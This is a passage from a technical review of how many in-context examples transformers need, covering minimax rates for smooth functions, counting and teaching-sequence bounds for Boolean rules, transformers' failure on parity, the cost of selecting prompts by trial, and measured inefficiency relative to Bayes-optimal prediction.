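Ching and colleagues' theorem covers any distribution of tasks with the stated smoothness, provided the noise is bounded and the inputs cover the whole cube. Its rate matches the classical lower bound without an extra logarithmic factor. Their proof uses linear attention, but they show that a softmax version can do the same with about ln²k layers.

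They also trained a 12-block transformer on random functions of three variables and tested it with 15 to 35 examples. It was more accurate than a local cubic fit whose window and penalty they tuned by cross-validation. The experiment is a weak test of the rate, because the predicted error falls by a factor of only 1.8 over that range. The cubic fit was also at a disadvantage, since a cubic in three variables has 20 coefficients, which 15 examples cannot determine. The transformer probably had a further advantage because it had been trained on about two million functions from the test distribution, while the cubic fit assumed only that the function was smooth.

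### Average tasks and worst tasks

The upper bounds so far concern a model's average error over a distribution of tasks, whereas a minimax lower bound concerns the worst task in a class. The average can be much lower. In an extreme example from Seo and Kim (2026), *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, every task is the zero function, so a model that always outputs zero makes no error. Kim and colleagues' assumptions only limit how large the coefficients can be, so they allow distributions nearly this easy. A model that matches the minimax rate on such a distribution could still be far from optimal.

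There are also distributions on which the average error cannot beat the rate. Seo and Kim construct one from bumps of random direction, like those in the lower-bound argument above. Even a learner that knows this distribution perfectly has to infer the directions from the prompt.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a lower bound of this kind for the task distributions covered by their upper bound. Even a method that knows the test distribution cannot reduce the average error at a faster rate than their pretrained transformer. This is stronger evidence of optimality than matching the minimax rate, because the upper and lower bounds concern the same average.

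Ma and colleagues also drop the assumption that every task is equally smooth. They pretrain on a mixture of smoothness levels and prove that the transformer reaches the right rate for each. A bound on the average error over the mixture would not establish this. With four inputs, k = 10,000 and equal numbers of tasks with α = 1 and α = 2, the two rates give errors of 0.046 and 0.010, which average 0.028. A bound of 0.028 on the average would allow the same error on the smooth tasks as on the rough ones.

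Their proof treats the transformer as an approximation of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which infers the smoothness from the prompt. Suppose that no function exceeds R in absolute value. If the test tasks come from a distribution μ instead of the pretraining distribution π, the excess risk over full knowledge of the task is at most

4R · √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E) + 2 · (the Bayes-optimal predictor's error under μ).

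E is the model's excess risk over the Bayes-optimal predictor in pretraining, and χ² measures how much more weight the test distribution gives to some tasks than pretraining did. Only the first term depends on the model's imperfections. If all the test tasks come from a type that made up 1% of pretraining, χ² + 1 is at most 100. With R = 1, getting the first term below 0.01 requires E to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make E arbitrarily small, but the result is asymptotic and doesn't give a practical number of sequences.

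In their experiments, a transformer pretrained on functions of varying smoothness had lower error when the test functions were smoother, and changing the test distribution made little difference.

### Inputs on several surfaces

The rates above get much worse as the number of input variables grows, but real inputs often vary in only a few ways. Photographs of one object from different angles have many pixels but depend on only a few numbers. Seo and Kim model such inputs as points near a collection of smooth curves and surfaces, whose number may grow with the length of the prompt. If surface j has dimension dⱼ and smoothness αⱼ and receives a share wⱼ of the inputs, the minimax rate is

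Σⱼ wⱼ · (k·wⱼ)^(−2αⱼ/(2αⱼ+dⱼ)).

Each surface has its own classical rate, based on the k·wⱼ examples that fall on it. Suppose 90% of inputs lie on a curve, 10% lie on a four-dimensional surface, and α = 2 on both. With 10,000 examples, the curve contributes 0.0006 to the error and the four-dimensional surface contributes 0.0032. The four-dimensional surface therefore produces over 80% of the error, although only a tenth of the queries fall on it.

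Seo and Kim prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. The upper bound requires each surface to have enough examples and the surfaces to be far enough apart that a window around the query contains only one of them. Small errors in the inputs are allowed.

The transformer in their proof first estimates the direction of the surface near the query and then fits a polynomial along it. Its depth is of order ln k and its size is polynomial, but the polynomial can be enormous. The weights encode the dimension and smoothness of each surface, along with a grid of candidate shapes. For a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space with α = 2, the bound on the number of candidates is of order k²³. Pretraining has to find a network that performs as well, and the number of tasks allowed for this in the theorem is polynomial, with an unstated exponent.

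### Structure shared across tasks

Smoothness is a weak assumption, and tasks in a real family often have much more in common. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, show the benefit of this shared structure with quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on all such quadratics and another on quadratics from a hidden two-dimensional subspace, then tested both on functions from that subspace. They also fitted a ridge regression with 21 coefficients to each prompt.

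| Examples | Trained on all quadratics | Trained on the subspace | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The second transformer did better with 4 examples than ridge regression did with 16. It had learned the subspace in pretraining, so it only had to use the prompt to locate the task within that subspace.

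Their theorem covers nonlinear families as well. They assume that about r^(−q) representative functions are enough to put one within distance r of every task, where q is the dimension of the family. The transformer in the proof stores these functions, compares the prompt's labels with each of them, and averages their values at the query, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. After pretraining on N sequences, each with its own task, the error is at most of order

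k^(−1/3) + (k²/N)^(2/(s+2)), with s = q + 3d/α,

up to logarithms. Here d is the dimension of the inputs.

The first term does not depend on any dimension, so dimension affects only the amount of pretraining needed, but that amount is large. With q = 2, d = 5 and α = 1, an error of order 0.1 requires about 1,000 examples per prompt and 3 × 10¹⁵ pretraining sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms.

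Shi and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound, and k^(−1/3) is unlikely to be the best possible rate. They compare it with the minimax rate for noisy labels, but their labels have no noise. Without noise, copying the label of the nearest example gives a squared error of order k^(−2α/d), because that example is typically about k^(−1/d) away. The theorem's rate in k is better only if d > 6α, so it is worse for the five-variable quadratics with α = 1. A learner that knows the basis of the two-dimensional subspace can usually determine the function exactly from two examples. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the bound for the value of shared structure.

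### Classification

For classification, *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* proves an optimal rate in the number of pretraining tasks, M, with the number of examples in the prompt, k, held fixed. It measures excess risk against the true probability of each class given the whole prompt. Like the Bayes gap in regression, this excess risk therefore leaves out the uncertainty that remains because k is small.

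The bound treats the whole prompt as one long input. With d input variables and c classes, this input has D = (d + c)(k + 1) numbers. If the class probabilities are β-smooth functions of the prompt, the excess risk is at most of order M^(−2β/(2β+D)), up to logarithmic factors and a factor of c⁵.

Adding examples makes this bound worse. With four variables, two classes, five examples and β = 2, D is 36 and halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many tasks. With ten examples, D is 66 and halving the bound takes about 185,000 times as many. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound for regression avoids this growth by using the fact that the order of the examples doesn't matter.

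A lower bound matches the rate, up to logarithmic factors, when class probabilities are rarely close to zero. The bound is for the class of all smooth functions of the prompt, including ones that depend on the order of the examples. When the examples are independent draws from one task, the true class probabilities cannot depend on that order, so the lower bound doesn't rule out a much faster rate for functions that ignore it.

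The same paper proves that a plain feed-forward network, which has no attention, also attains this rate, so at this level of generality the theory gives no reason to prefer transformers.

### Unproved training and unknown constants

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent finds the required weights. Kim et al. and Shi et al. both assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss on the pretraining data. Ching et al. allow the loss to exceed the minimum by the same order as the target error, which is about 0.01 in the four-variable example. Seo and Kim include this excess as a separate term in their bound, so a loss 0.05 above the minimum adds an error of order 0.05. Researchers usually cannot check these conditions for a deep transformer, because they don't know the minimum loss.

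The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so even an optimal rate does not tell a user how many examples are enough.

The rates of Kim and colleagues and of Ching and colleagues describe a series of models, each designed and pretrained for its own value of k. Ching and colleagues build the window's width into the weights, and Kim and colleagues choose the number of features to suit the prompt length. Adding examples to the prompt of a single frozen model may not bring the same improvement. For example, if Kim and colleagues' model has the 100 features that suit prompts of 10,000 examples, the error from the missing features can stay at about 0.01 however many examples are added.

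## What is the smallest number of examples any learner would need?

For tasks simpler than estimating smooth functions, short arguments give an explicit minimum number of examples. This minimum applies to every learner, even one with unlimited computing power, so a transformer can need fewer only if it has already learned something about the task in pretraining.

### Counting the labels

If two rules give the same labels on k inputs chosen without knowing the target rule, no learner can tell them apart from those labels. A learner can therefore identify every rule in a class exactly only if each rule produces a different pattern of labels. Boolean labels are 0 or 1, so k of them can form at most 2^k patterns, and 2^k must be at least the number of rules.

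There are 3²⁰ conjunctions of 20 variables, and log₂(3²⁰) is 31.7, so a learner needs at least 32 labels to be sure of identifying the right one. With fewer, it can still guess correctly, but if all the conjunctions are equally likely, its chance of naming the right one after 25 labels is at most 2²⁵/3²⁰, or about 1%.

The bound is tight only if each label splits the remaining rules about evenly, which rarely happens with conjunctions. A conjunction with ten terms is true for one input in 1,024, so a label on a random input gives a learner that knows the number of terms only about 0.01 bits of information.

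In the worst case, learning a conjunction requires far more than 32 examples. The rule that requires all 20 variables to be 1 and the rule that omits x₁ differ only on the input where x₁ is 0 and the other variables are 1, so a learner needs that example to distinguish them. For every input, there is a pair of conjunctions that differ only on that input, so a fixed list of examples that works for all conjunctions must contain all 1,048,576 inputs.

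### What pretraining can remove

If pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to 100 equally likely tasks, the counting bound falls from 32 labels to 7, because six binary labels can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 tasks and seven can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128.

Whether seven examples are enough depends on the tasks. If any two tasks agree on a random input half the time, each of the 99 wrong tasks fits k independent examples with probability 2^(−k), so 14 examples identify the right task at least 99% of the time. The worst case takes 99 examples, and it occurs when one task outputs 1 on every input and each of the others outputs 0 on a single input of its own and 1 on the rest.

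The opposite extreme is a learner that considers every possible function equally likely. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) proves that, for rules that combine pairs of concepts, such a learner learns nothing from the examples about pairs outside the prompt. However long the prompt is, the best possible accuracy on a new pair is 1 divided by the number of possible outputs, which is 50% for Boolean labels.

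### Exact and approximate learning

The bound of 32 labels applies to identifying a conjunction exactly, whereas the first section's 250 examples are for finding, with 95% probability, a rule with at most 10% error.

The difference between these goals can be extreme. With uniformly random inputs, a conjunction of four or more terms outputs 1 at most one time in 16. A learner that always answers 0 therefore has an error of at most 6.25% on these conjunctions without seeing any examples. All but 9,921 of the 3.5 billion conjunctions have at least four terms.

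But a PAC guarantee has to hold for every input distribution, and some distributions make learning much harder. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues construct such a distribution from a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For conjunctions, the 20 inputs with exactly one 0 form such a set. If the rule has no negated variables, each input's label shows only whether the rule includes the variable that is 0.

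Now let one of these inputs be common, and let the other 19 share a total probability of q. A learner can only guess the label of a rare input it hasn't seen, so after k examples its average error over these rules is at least

(q/2) · (1 − q/19)^k.

The hardest choice for the learner is q = 19/(k + 1), which makes the lower bound on average error about 19/(2e·k), where e is 2.718. At k = 34 the bound is still 0.101, so a learner needs at least 35 examples to guarantee an average error below 0.1 for every conjunction. Averaging the finite-class bound over its possible errors shows that 230 examples, or (ln|H| + 1)/0.1, are enough.

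The PAC version of the lower bound is weaker. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples, where V is the VC dimension. For the 20-variable class and ε = 0.1, this gives 6 examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improve the constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises the bound to 16. The finite-class bound at δ = 0.01 is 266.

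For conjunctions over n variables, the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to n/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε, so they differ only by a constant factor.

### Telling two tasks apart

When labels are noisy, measuring how often two tasks produce similar prompts is more useful than counting patterns. Let P and Q be the distributions over examples for two equally likely tasks, and define their overlap as ρ = Σ √(P(z)·Q(z)), summed over the possible examples z. The overlap is 1 if the tasks are identical and 0 if they have no examples in common. For k independent examples, the overlap is ρ^k.

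The best test picks the task that makes the prompt more probable. Its error is half the sum, over all prompts, of the smaller of the two probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at least ρ^(2k)/2, so every test has error at least ρ^(2k)/4.

The exact rate at which the error shrinks depends on the Chernoff information,

C = −min over λ of ln Σ P(z)^λ · Q(z)^(1−λ), with λ between 0 and 1.

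TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* gives the standard theorem that the lowest possible error shrinks as e^(−kC) for large k, so reaching an error of δ takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/C examples.

In the first section's example, a label is 1 with probability 0.9 under one task and 0.5 under the other. Here ρ is 0.894 and C is 0.112 nats. For an error of 1%, the overlap inequality requires at least 15 examples, while ln(1/δ)/C is 41. The exact minimum, found by adding up the binomial probabilities, is 24. The earlier figure of 13 was only the number of examples needed for the expected evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1.

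*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows that the formula can also fail when one task is rare. Suppose labels are always 0 under one task and are 1 with probability 0.1 under the other. The rarer task has a prior of 0.001, so always guessing the common one gives an error of 0.001. The aim is to cut that error to 0.0001.

Only 22 examples are needed if the rare task is the only one that can produce a 1, because a single 1 then proves that the rare task is the right one. If the rare task always gives 0, the learner needs 88 examples, because only a long run of zeros can outweigh the prior. The formula gives 88 in both cases.

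Pensia and colleagues give expressions for the number of examples needed to distinguish two tasks. These are correct up to a constant factor, provided the tasks are not too far apart. When the target error is a fixed fraction of the prior, the number of examples is proportional to the initial uncertainty about the task divided by the information in one example. This generalizes the counting bound, where the uncertainty is 31.7 bits and an example provides at most one bit.

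### One example per unknown weight

In noiseless linear regression, each example gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights. With fewer than d independent equations, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and their predictions for a query outside the span of the inputs include every real number. With d independent equations, only one weight vector fits. So d independent examples are both necessary and sufficient, which means 20 for Garg and colleagues' linear functions.

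Here too, a learner needs fewer examples if its answers don't have to be exact. If the d weights are standard normal, the best average error after k examples is 1 − k/d, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. With d = 20, reaching an average error of 0.1 takes 18 examples.

The requirement of d examples also assumes that the learner knows nothing else about the weights. A noiseless real-valued label has unlimited precision, so it can carry far more than one bit. If all 20 weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9, a single example with inputs 1, 10, 100 and so on has a label whose digits are the weights. If pretraining has narrowed the task to 100 known weight vectors, one example with a random continuous input almost surely identifies the right one.

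### A teacher who knows the answer

The counting bound assumes that nobody uses the target rule to choose the inputs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a teacher who does. They define a teaching sequence for a rule as a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class.

The sequence of examples must work for every learner that outputs a rule consistent with them. This requirement excludes secret codes, such as an agreement that a certain input stands for a certain rule.

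In their example there are five variables, and the target is "not v₁, and v₂, and v₅". The full sequence has five examples:

| Input (v₁ to v₅) | Label | What it establishes | Conjunctions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 243 |
| 01001 | 1 | Each variable can appear with only one sign | 32 |
| 01111 | 1 | v₃ and v₄ are not in the rule | 8 |
| 11001 | 0 | "Not v₁" is in the rule | 4 |
| 00001 | 0 | v₂ is in the rule | 2 |
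| 01000 | 0 | v₅ is in the rule | 1 |

Distinguishing 243 rules would take eight labels by a simple count. The teacher needs only five because the choice of inputs also carries information. The first example alone rules out 211 of the 243 rules, and a learner choosing inputs blindly could do that only by luck.

Goldman and Kearns prove that identifying a conjunction with r terms takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if it uses all n variables. Ruling out both an omitted variable and its negation takes two positive examples, and each negative example can establish only one term. With 20 variables, a three-term conjunction takes five examples, and no conjunction takes more than 21.

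A teacher doesn't always help this much. Consider a class of 100 tasks in which one task always answers 1 and each of the others answers 1 on every input except one, with a different exception for each task. Teaching the task that always answers 1 takes 99 examples. Without that task in the class, one example is enough to teach any of the others.

### Which Boolean functions transformers learn

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs by Learning to Learn Discrete Functions* (2023), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues trained transformers on prompts from various classes of Boolean functions, with a new function in each prompt. They compared the transformers with nearest neighbour, which copies labels from the most similar inputs, and with a small neural network trained by gradient descent on the same examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on one final query.

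| Function class | Variables | Examples | Transformer | Nearest neighbour | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 69 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or" | 28 | 99 | 95.2 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Majority vote of a hidden subset | 28 | 99 | 91.5 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| Thresholds with weights −1, 0 or 1 | 28 | 69 | 85.3 | 77.1 | 89.6 |
| Parity of 2 hidden variables | 10 | 139 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
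| Parity of 3 hidden variables | 20 | 139 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 50.2 |
| Parity of any hidden subset | 20 | 139 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its relevant variables are 1. The transformers got about 50% of parity outputs right, the same as guessing, so they learned essentially nothing. Four other architectures, including an LSTM, did no better, though the LSTM matched the transformer's perfect score on conjunctions.

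The counting bound for conjunctions of 28 variables would be 45 labels, but it doesn't apply to this experiment because the inputs depend on the target rule. Long conjunctions are almost always 0 on random inputs, so the researchers altered some inputs to satisfy the target rule until at least 30% of the labels were 1. The first positive example cuts the number of possible rules from 3²⁸ to 2²⁸, which gives the learner 16 bits of information.

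They then trained transformers on prompts that began with a teaching sequence. After the sequence, the transformers predicted with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all five classes tested, including conjunctions and sparse parities (those with a known, small number of relevant variables). The conjunctions had about eight terms on average, so their sequences were around ten examples long. The small network trained on a teaching sequence alone did not predict accurately.

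Transformers trained only on random examples could not take advantage of a teaching sequence. They still learned the rule, but needed more examples. Transformers trained only on teaching sequences did poorly without one. When half of the training prompts began with a teaching sequence, a single model performed nearly optimally with or without one.

It's less clear that these models eliminate rules one by one, as in the table above. In each conjunction's sequence, the irrelevant variables flip between the first two examples and the relevant ones don't. A model that has learned this convention can read the whole rule from two examples. For sparse parities, each teaching input has a single 1, at a relevant variable, and every label is 1, so the inputs alone identify the relevant variables. Goldman and Kearns's definition rules out reliance on such conventions, but training on these prompts rewards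 it.

### Why parity is hard

Lack of information does not explain the failure on parity. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in 20 unknown bits, one for each variable. There are 2²⁰ parities, so the counting bound is 20 labels, and 20 linearly independent inputs are enough to reach it. Thirty random examples determine the function more than 99.9% of the time. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds it in a few thousand steps.

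How hard parities are to learn depends on the algorithm. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with 19 of the 20 bits correct is no more accurate than a random guess. Statistical-query learners, which rely only on averages over many examples, therefore need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, gradient-based methods with limited precision have much the same limit. A transformer that imitates gradient descent on its prompt would have it too.

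For three conjunctions joined by "or", there is again a gap between the number of examples any learner needs and the number a known efficient algorithm uses. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' lower bound for this class is proportional to n/ε, but the best efficient algorithm they knew of used a number of examples proportional to n³/ε. Both figures are for the worst case, so they don't contradict the transformer's 95% on randomly drawn functions.

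Even the computational explanation fails for the parity of two variables out of ten. There are only 45 candidate functions, and 13 random examples rule out all but the correct one at least 99% of the time. The small network learned this function perfectly by gradient descent from the same 139 examples, so the obstacle must be in pretraining or in what the architecture can represent.

Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to perform Gaussian elimination because they process the prompt in parallel. But a model can check 45 candidates in parallel, so parallel processing doesn't explain the failure in the two-variable case. Pretraining is the more likely obstacle, because the gradients fell almost to zero within a few iterations. The researchers don't identify the exact cause. The models' success with teaching sequences also suggests that they can compute a sparse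 parity but fail to discover which variables matter.

Training a transformer to write out intermediate steps can remove the obstacle. In experiments in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, a standard transformer trained this way learned sparse parities in context. For parities of three variables, the number of training tasks it needed to handle unseen tasks grew roughly as D ln D, where D is the total number of variables.

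*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified one-layer transformer with linear attention. Training first supervises every running parity, such as x₂, then x₂ ⊕ x₅, then x₂ ⊕ x₅ ⊕ x₇, where ⊕ adds modulo 2. The model then learns to output the final parity in one step. But this model stores one hidden parity in its weights and doesn't infer a new one from each prompt.

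Small details of training, such as how tasks are chosen for each batch, can matter as much. The tasks in *Learning to grok* (2024) have the form ax + by modulo 29, so two independent examples are enough to determine a and b. Transformers given up to 32 examples learned such tasks when each training batch contained a structured selection of tasks, but could not learn any when the batches were drawn at random.

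### The cost of choosing examples by trial

Language model users rarely have a teaching sequence. They often try several prompts on labelled data and keep the best one, so they use labelled examples that never appear in the final prompt.

Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, calculate how misleading the winner's score can be. If a user scores M prompts on the same s examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the winner's true error exceeds its measured error by at most

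√( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2s) ).

For 64 prompts and 64 scored examples, the error bound on a score is 0.236 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 1,431 scored examples, compared with 600 for a single prompt fixed in advance. The formula measures the reliability of a score, not the number of examples a model needs to learn a task.

A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on ln M and s, where M is the number of prompts and s the number of scored examples, is unavoidable in general. If all the prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the one that scores best is just the luckiest. Two language models were tested on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with 64 prompts and 64 scored examples. The average gap was only 0.023 for one model and 0.028 for the other, while the bound on the average was 0.180. The prompts tended to fail on the same questions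 and differed in real quality, and both reduce the role of luck.

Each of those prompts contained four or eight examples. Most of the recipes selected them from a bank of 2,000 labelled examples by similarity to the query. A count of k = 8 therefore leaves out most of the labelled data used to produce the result.

Li and Long also show that the measured error can be misleading when the user chooses which examples to score. Someone with n labelled examples can report only k on which the prompt succeeds, which makes the measured error zero. The true error can still be as high as 1 − 2k/n, which is 0.99 when 64 examples are chosen from 12,800. No correction based only on n, k and δ can be useful in that case.

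### Where the bounds meet

The numbers below are for examples in the prompt. "Necessary" means for any learner without further knowledge of the task.

| Setting | Necessary | Sufficient | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming any 20-variable conjunction exactly, fixed list of inputs | 1,048,576 (32 by counting alone) | 1,048,576 | Yes |
| The same with a helpful teacher | 21 | 21 | Yes |
| Learning a 20-variable conjunction to an average error of 0.1, any input distribution | 35 | 230 | Up to a constant factor |
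| Identifying one of 100 Boolean tasks, well-chosen inputs | 7 | 7 to 99, depending on the tasks | Only if inputs split the tasks evenly |
| Telling label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 apart with 1% error | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| Noiseless linear regression with 20 unknown weights | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Parity of any subset of 20 variables | 20 | 20 independent inputs, or about 30 random ones | Yes, but trained transformers failed with 139 |
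| Smooth functions of 4 variables (α = 2), squared error ε | Order of 1/ε² | Order of 1/ε² | In rate, with unknown constants |
| Wies and colleagues' theorem, the earlier example with 1,000 tasks | No useful lower bound known | About 13,400 | Unknown |
| Shi and colleagues' nonlinear families, error of order 0.1 | No useful lower bound known | About 1,000, ignoring constants | Unknown |

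## How many more examples do trained transformers use than the optimum?

The failure on parity shows that a trained transformer can need far more examples than the information in them requires. To measure the shortfall on tasks that transformers do learn, Joo and Klabjan used a family of functions for which a program can calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction exactly. Each function has one input x between −5 and 5 and is a sum of waves:

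f(x) = [w₀ + Σⱼ (aⱼ cos(jπx/5) + bⱼ sin(jπx/5))] / √(2m + 1), with j running from 1 to m.

The number of frequencies, m, is a random whole number from 1 to 10, the weights are normally distributed, and the labels are noisy. The model has to infer m (task identification) and estimate 2m + 1 weights (within-task learning).

Joo and Klabjan trained a separate 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture for each of nine combinations of noise and signal strength. Each model trained for a million steps on 64 fresh prompts per step, with 50 examples in a full-length prompt, and was then tested on prompts of up to 100 examples.

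The benchmark is the Bayes-optimal prediction, computed by Bayesian model averaging, which fits a ridge regression for each of the ten values of m and weights their predictions by the posterior probability of each m. The researchers also tested three methods that need less computation and use a single m. One picks the most probable value. The other two, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), trade goodness of fit against the number of weights. BIC's penalty per weight grows with ln k, so in long prompts it favours simpler functions than AIC does.

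### Near-optimal for easy targets, worse for hard ones

The performance ratio is the number of examples a method needs to reach an error target, divided by the number the best method needs to reach the same target. If the transformer needs 29 examples and the best method, Bayesian averaging, needs 20, the transformer's ratio is 1.45.

Joo and Klabjan used the transformer's errors at different prompt lengths as targets and ranked them from easy to hard. The transformer took 19 examples on average to reach the target at the 30th percentile of difficulty. Up to that percentile, the mean ratio of the number of examples it needed to the number Bayesian averaging needed was at most 1.1. The ratio was about 1.2 at the 70th percentile and 1.45 at the 99th. These averages exclude targets the transformer never reached, for which the ratio would be infinite.

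The comparison with the three methods that need less computation used targets that either the transformer or AIC had reached. For the easiest 30% of targets, the transformer needed the fewest examples in all nine combinations of noise and signal. It had learned in pretraining to hedge between values of m, while the other methods had to pick one on little evidence. From the 80th percentile of difficulty up, it missed the target in about a fifth of cases (about two of the nine combinations), even when allowed three times as many examples as the best method needed.

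That threefold allowance was not always tested in full, because test prompts stopped at 100 examples. If the best method needs 50 examples, the allowance would be 150. For such targets, the result shows only that 100 examples were not enough.

The transformer's error kept falling as prompts grew, but after a few examples its predictions stopped getting closer to the Bayes-optimal predictions. The predictions of BIC and of the most-probable-m method kept getting closer.

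### Why a small fixed error costs so many examples

A model's avoidable error is the Bayes-optimal predictor's error (the Bayes risk) plus the model's excess risk over that predictor. More examples reduce the Bayes risk. If they don't also reduce the excess risk, the model needs enough examples to bring the Bayes risk below the target error by at least the amount of the excess risk.

Joo and Klabjan illustrate this with a Bayes risk proportional to 1/√k. If it is exactly 1/√k and the excess risk is 0.02 at every k, the model needs a Bayes risk of 0.08 to reach a target of 0.1. That takes 1/0.08², or about 156, examples.

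| Target for avoidable error | Bayes-optimal predictor | Model with excess risk 0.02 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 156 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,111 | 2.8 |
| 0.03 | 1,111 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | Never | |

The number of extra examples needed rises because each new example lowers the Bayes risk by less than the one before. The 101st example lowers it by 0.0005 and the 401st by only 0.00006, but the transformer's excess risk is 0.02 in both cases.

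Their theorem generalizes this. Suppose the excess risk stays at or above some Δ from a certain prompt length onwards, and the Bayes-optimal predictor needs K examples to reach the target, where K is at or beyond that length. Then the model needs at least t more examples, where t is the smallest number for which the Bayes risk falls by more than Δ between K − 1 and K + t examples. For the target of 0.1, this gives a minimum of 55 extra examples, close to the 56 in the table. A second theorem shows that this minimum can stay constant as targets get harder only if each example always lowers the Bayes risk by at least Δ, or if the reduction per example hardly declines, and neither is true in most statistical problems.

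The number of extra examples a fixed excess requires depends on how fast the Bayes risk falls. Joo and Klabjan write that other common rates, including 1/k and an exponential, yield similar results, but the number of extra examples differs a great deal. With a Bayes risk of 1/k, reaching the target of 0.05 takes 33 examples instead of 20. With e^(−k), it takes only ln(0.05/0.03), or about half an example, more. A fixed excess therefore adds many more examples when the prompt has to determine continuous weights than when it only has to identify one of several well-separated tasks.

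If the Bayes risk falls as 1/k, a measured ratio of 1.1 means that 9% of the transformer's avoidable error is excess risk, and a ratio of 1.45 means that 31% is.

The ratio of excess risk to Bayes risk can grow even when the excess risk shrinks, as long as the Bayes risk shrinks faster. In Wakayama and Suzuki's three-type experiment, at the lowest noise level, the transformer's excess risk fell from 1.12 at k = 1 to 0.047 at k = 5. The Bayes risk fell by a much larger factor, so the ratio rose from 6% to 43%. At the highest noise level, the ratio was 7% at both values of k.

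### Is the inefficiency intrinsic?

Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency "intrinsic to the ICL mechanism itself" (ICL is in-context learning). Their theorem can't establish that, because it assumes the decisive point, that the excess risk never falls below Δ. The support for this assumption comes from their experiments, most of which used models with only about 9.5 million weights.

Many of the hard targets also lie outside the training range. On average, the transformer reached the 60th percentile of difficulty at 50 examples, the length of its longest training prompts. The ratio there is between 1.1 and 1.2, so most of the rise to 1.45 happens on prompts longer than any it trained on.

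Joo and Klabjan anticipate this objection, pointing out that some inefficiency appears within the training range and that the error curves have no visible break at 50 examples except in two combinations with relatively high noise. They also trained models on prompts of 100 and 200 examples, and others with half, double and triple the layers, attention heads and embedding size. Longer training prompts and larger models both lowered the excess risk, but it did not fall towards zero as the prompt grew in either case.

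These checks make it unlikely that a short training prompt is the whole explanation, though they cover only one combination of noise and signal. Part of the remaining excess may come from unfinished optimization, because the main experiments, at least, used a constant learning rate, which tends to leave weights fluctuating around a minimum.

A floor can exist in every model without being intrinsic, as in the single linear attention layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Joo and Klabjan's assumption holds for that layer at any pretraining prompt length, but increasing the length from 40 to 400 examples lowers the floor from 0.12 to 0.0025, and longer prompts bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

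The upper bounds in earlier sections have the same form. They describe what happens as pretraining grows, whereas Joo and Klabjan fix the model and let the prompt grow, so both can be right. A user with a particular target needs to know how much pretraining makes Δ small enough. In the example above, cutting the excess from 0.02 to 0.002 reduces the number of examples needed for a target of 0.05 from 1,111 to 434.

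Joo and Klabjan argue from scaling laws that such a cut would take an exponential increase in data or computation. A power law implies a smaller increase, though it can still be large. Under Wakayama and Suzuki's bound with α = 1, a tenfold cut takes about a hundred times as much pretraining data for one input variable and 10,000 times as much for five.

The most direct counterexample so far is a theorem from November 2026 in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It concerns estimating a single quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, when the rest of the data's distribution can take almost any smooth form. An estimator is called efficient if its variance in large samples reaches the known lower limit for well-behaved estimators. It must match the limit's constant factor as well as its rate. For example,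 the median of normally distributed data has 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so it needs 57% more data for the same precision, although both errors shrink at the same rate.

Yan and colleagues prove that a pretrained transformer can be efficient, meaning that its ratio to the best method tends to 1. They first show that the posterior mean is efficient if the pretraining distribution is spread evenly enough and its complexity grows slowly with the sample size. They then show that a large enough transformer, given enough simulated datasets, gets so close to the posterior mean that the difference is negligible compared with the sampling error.

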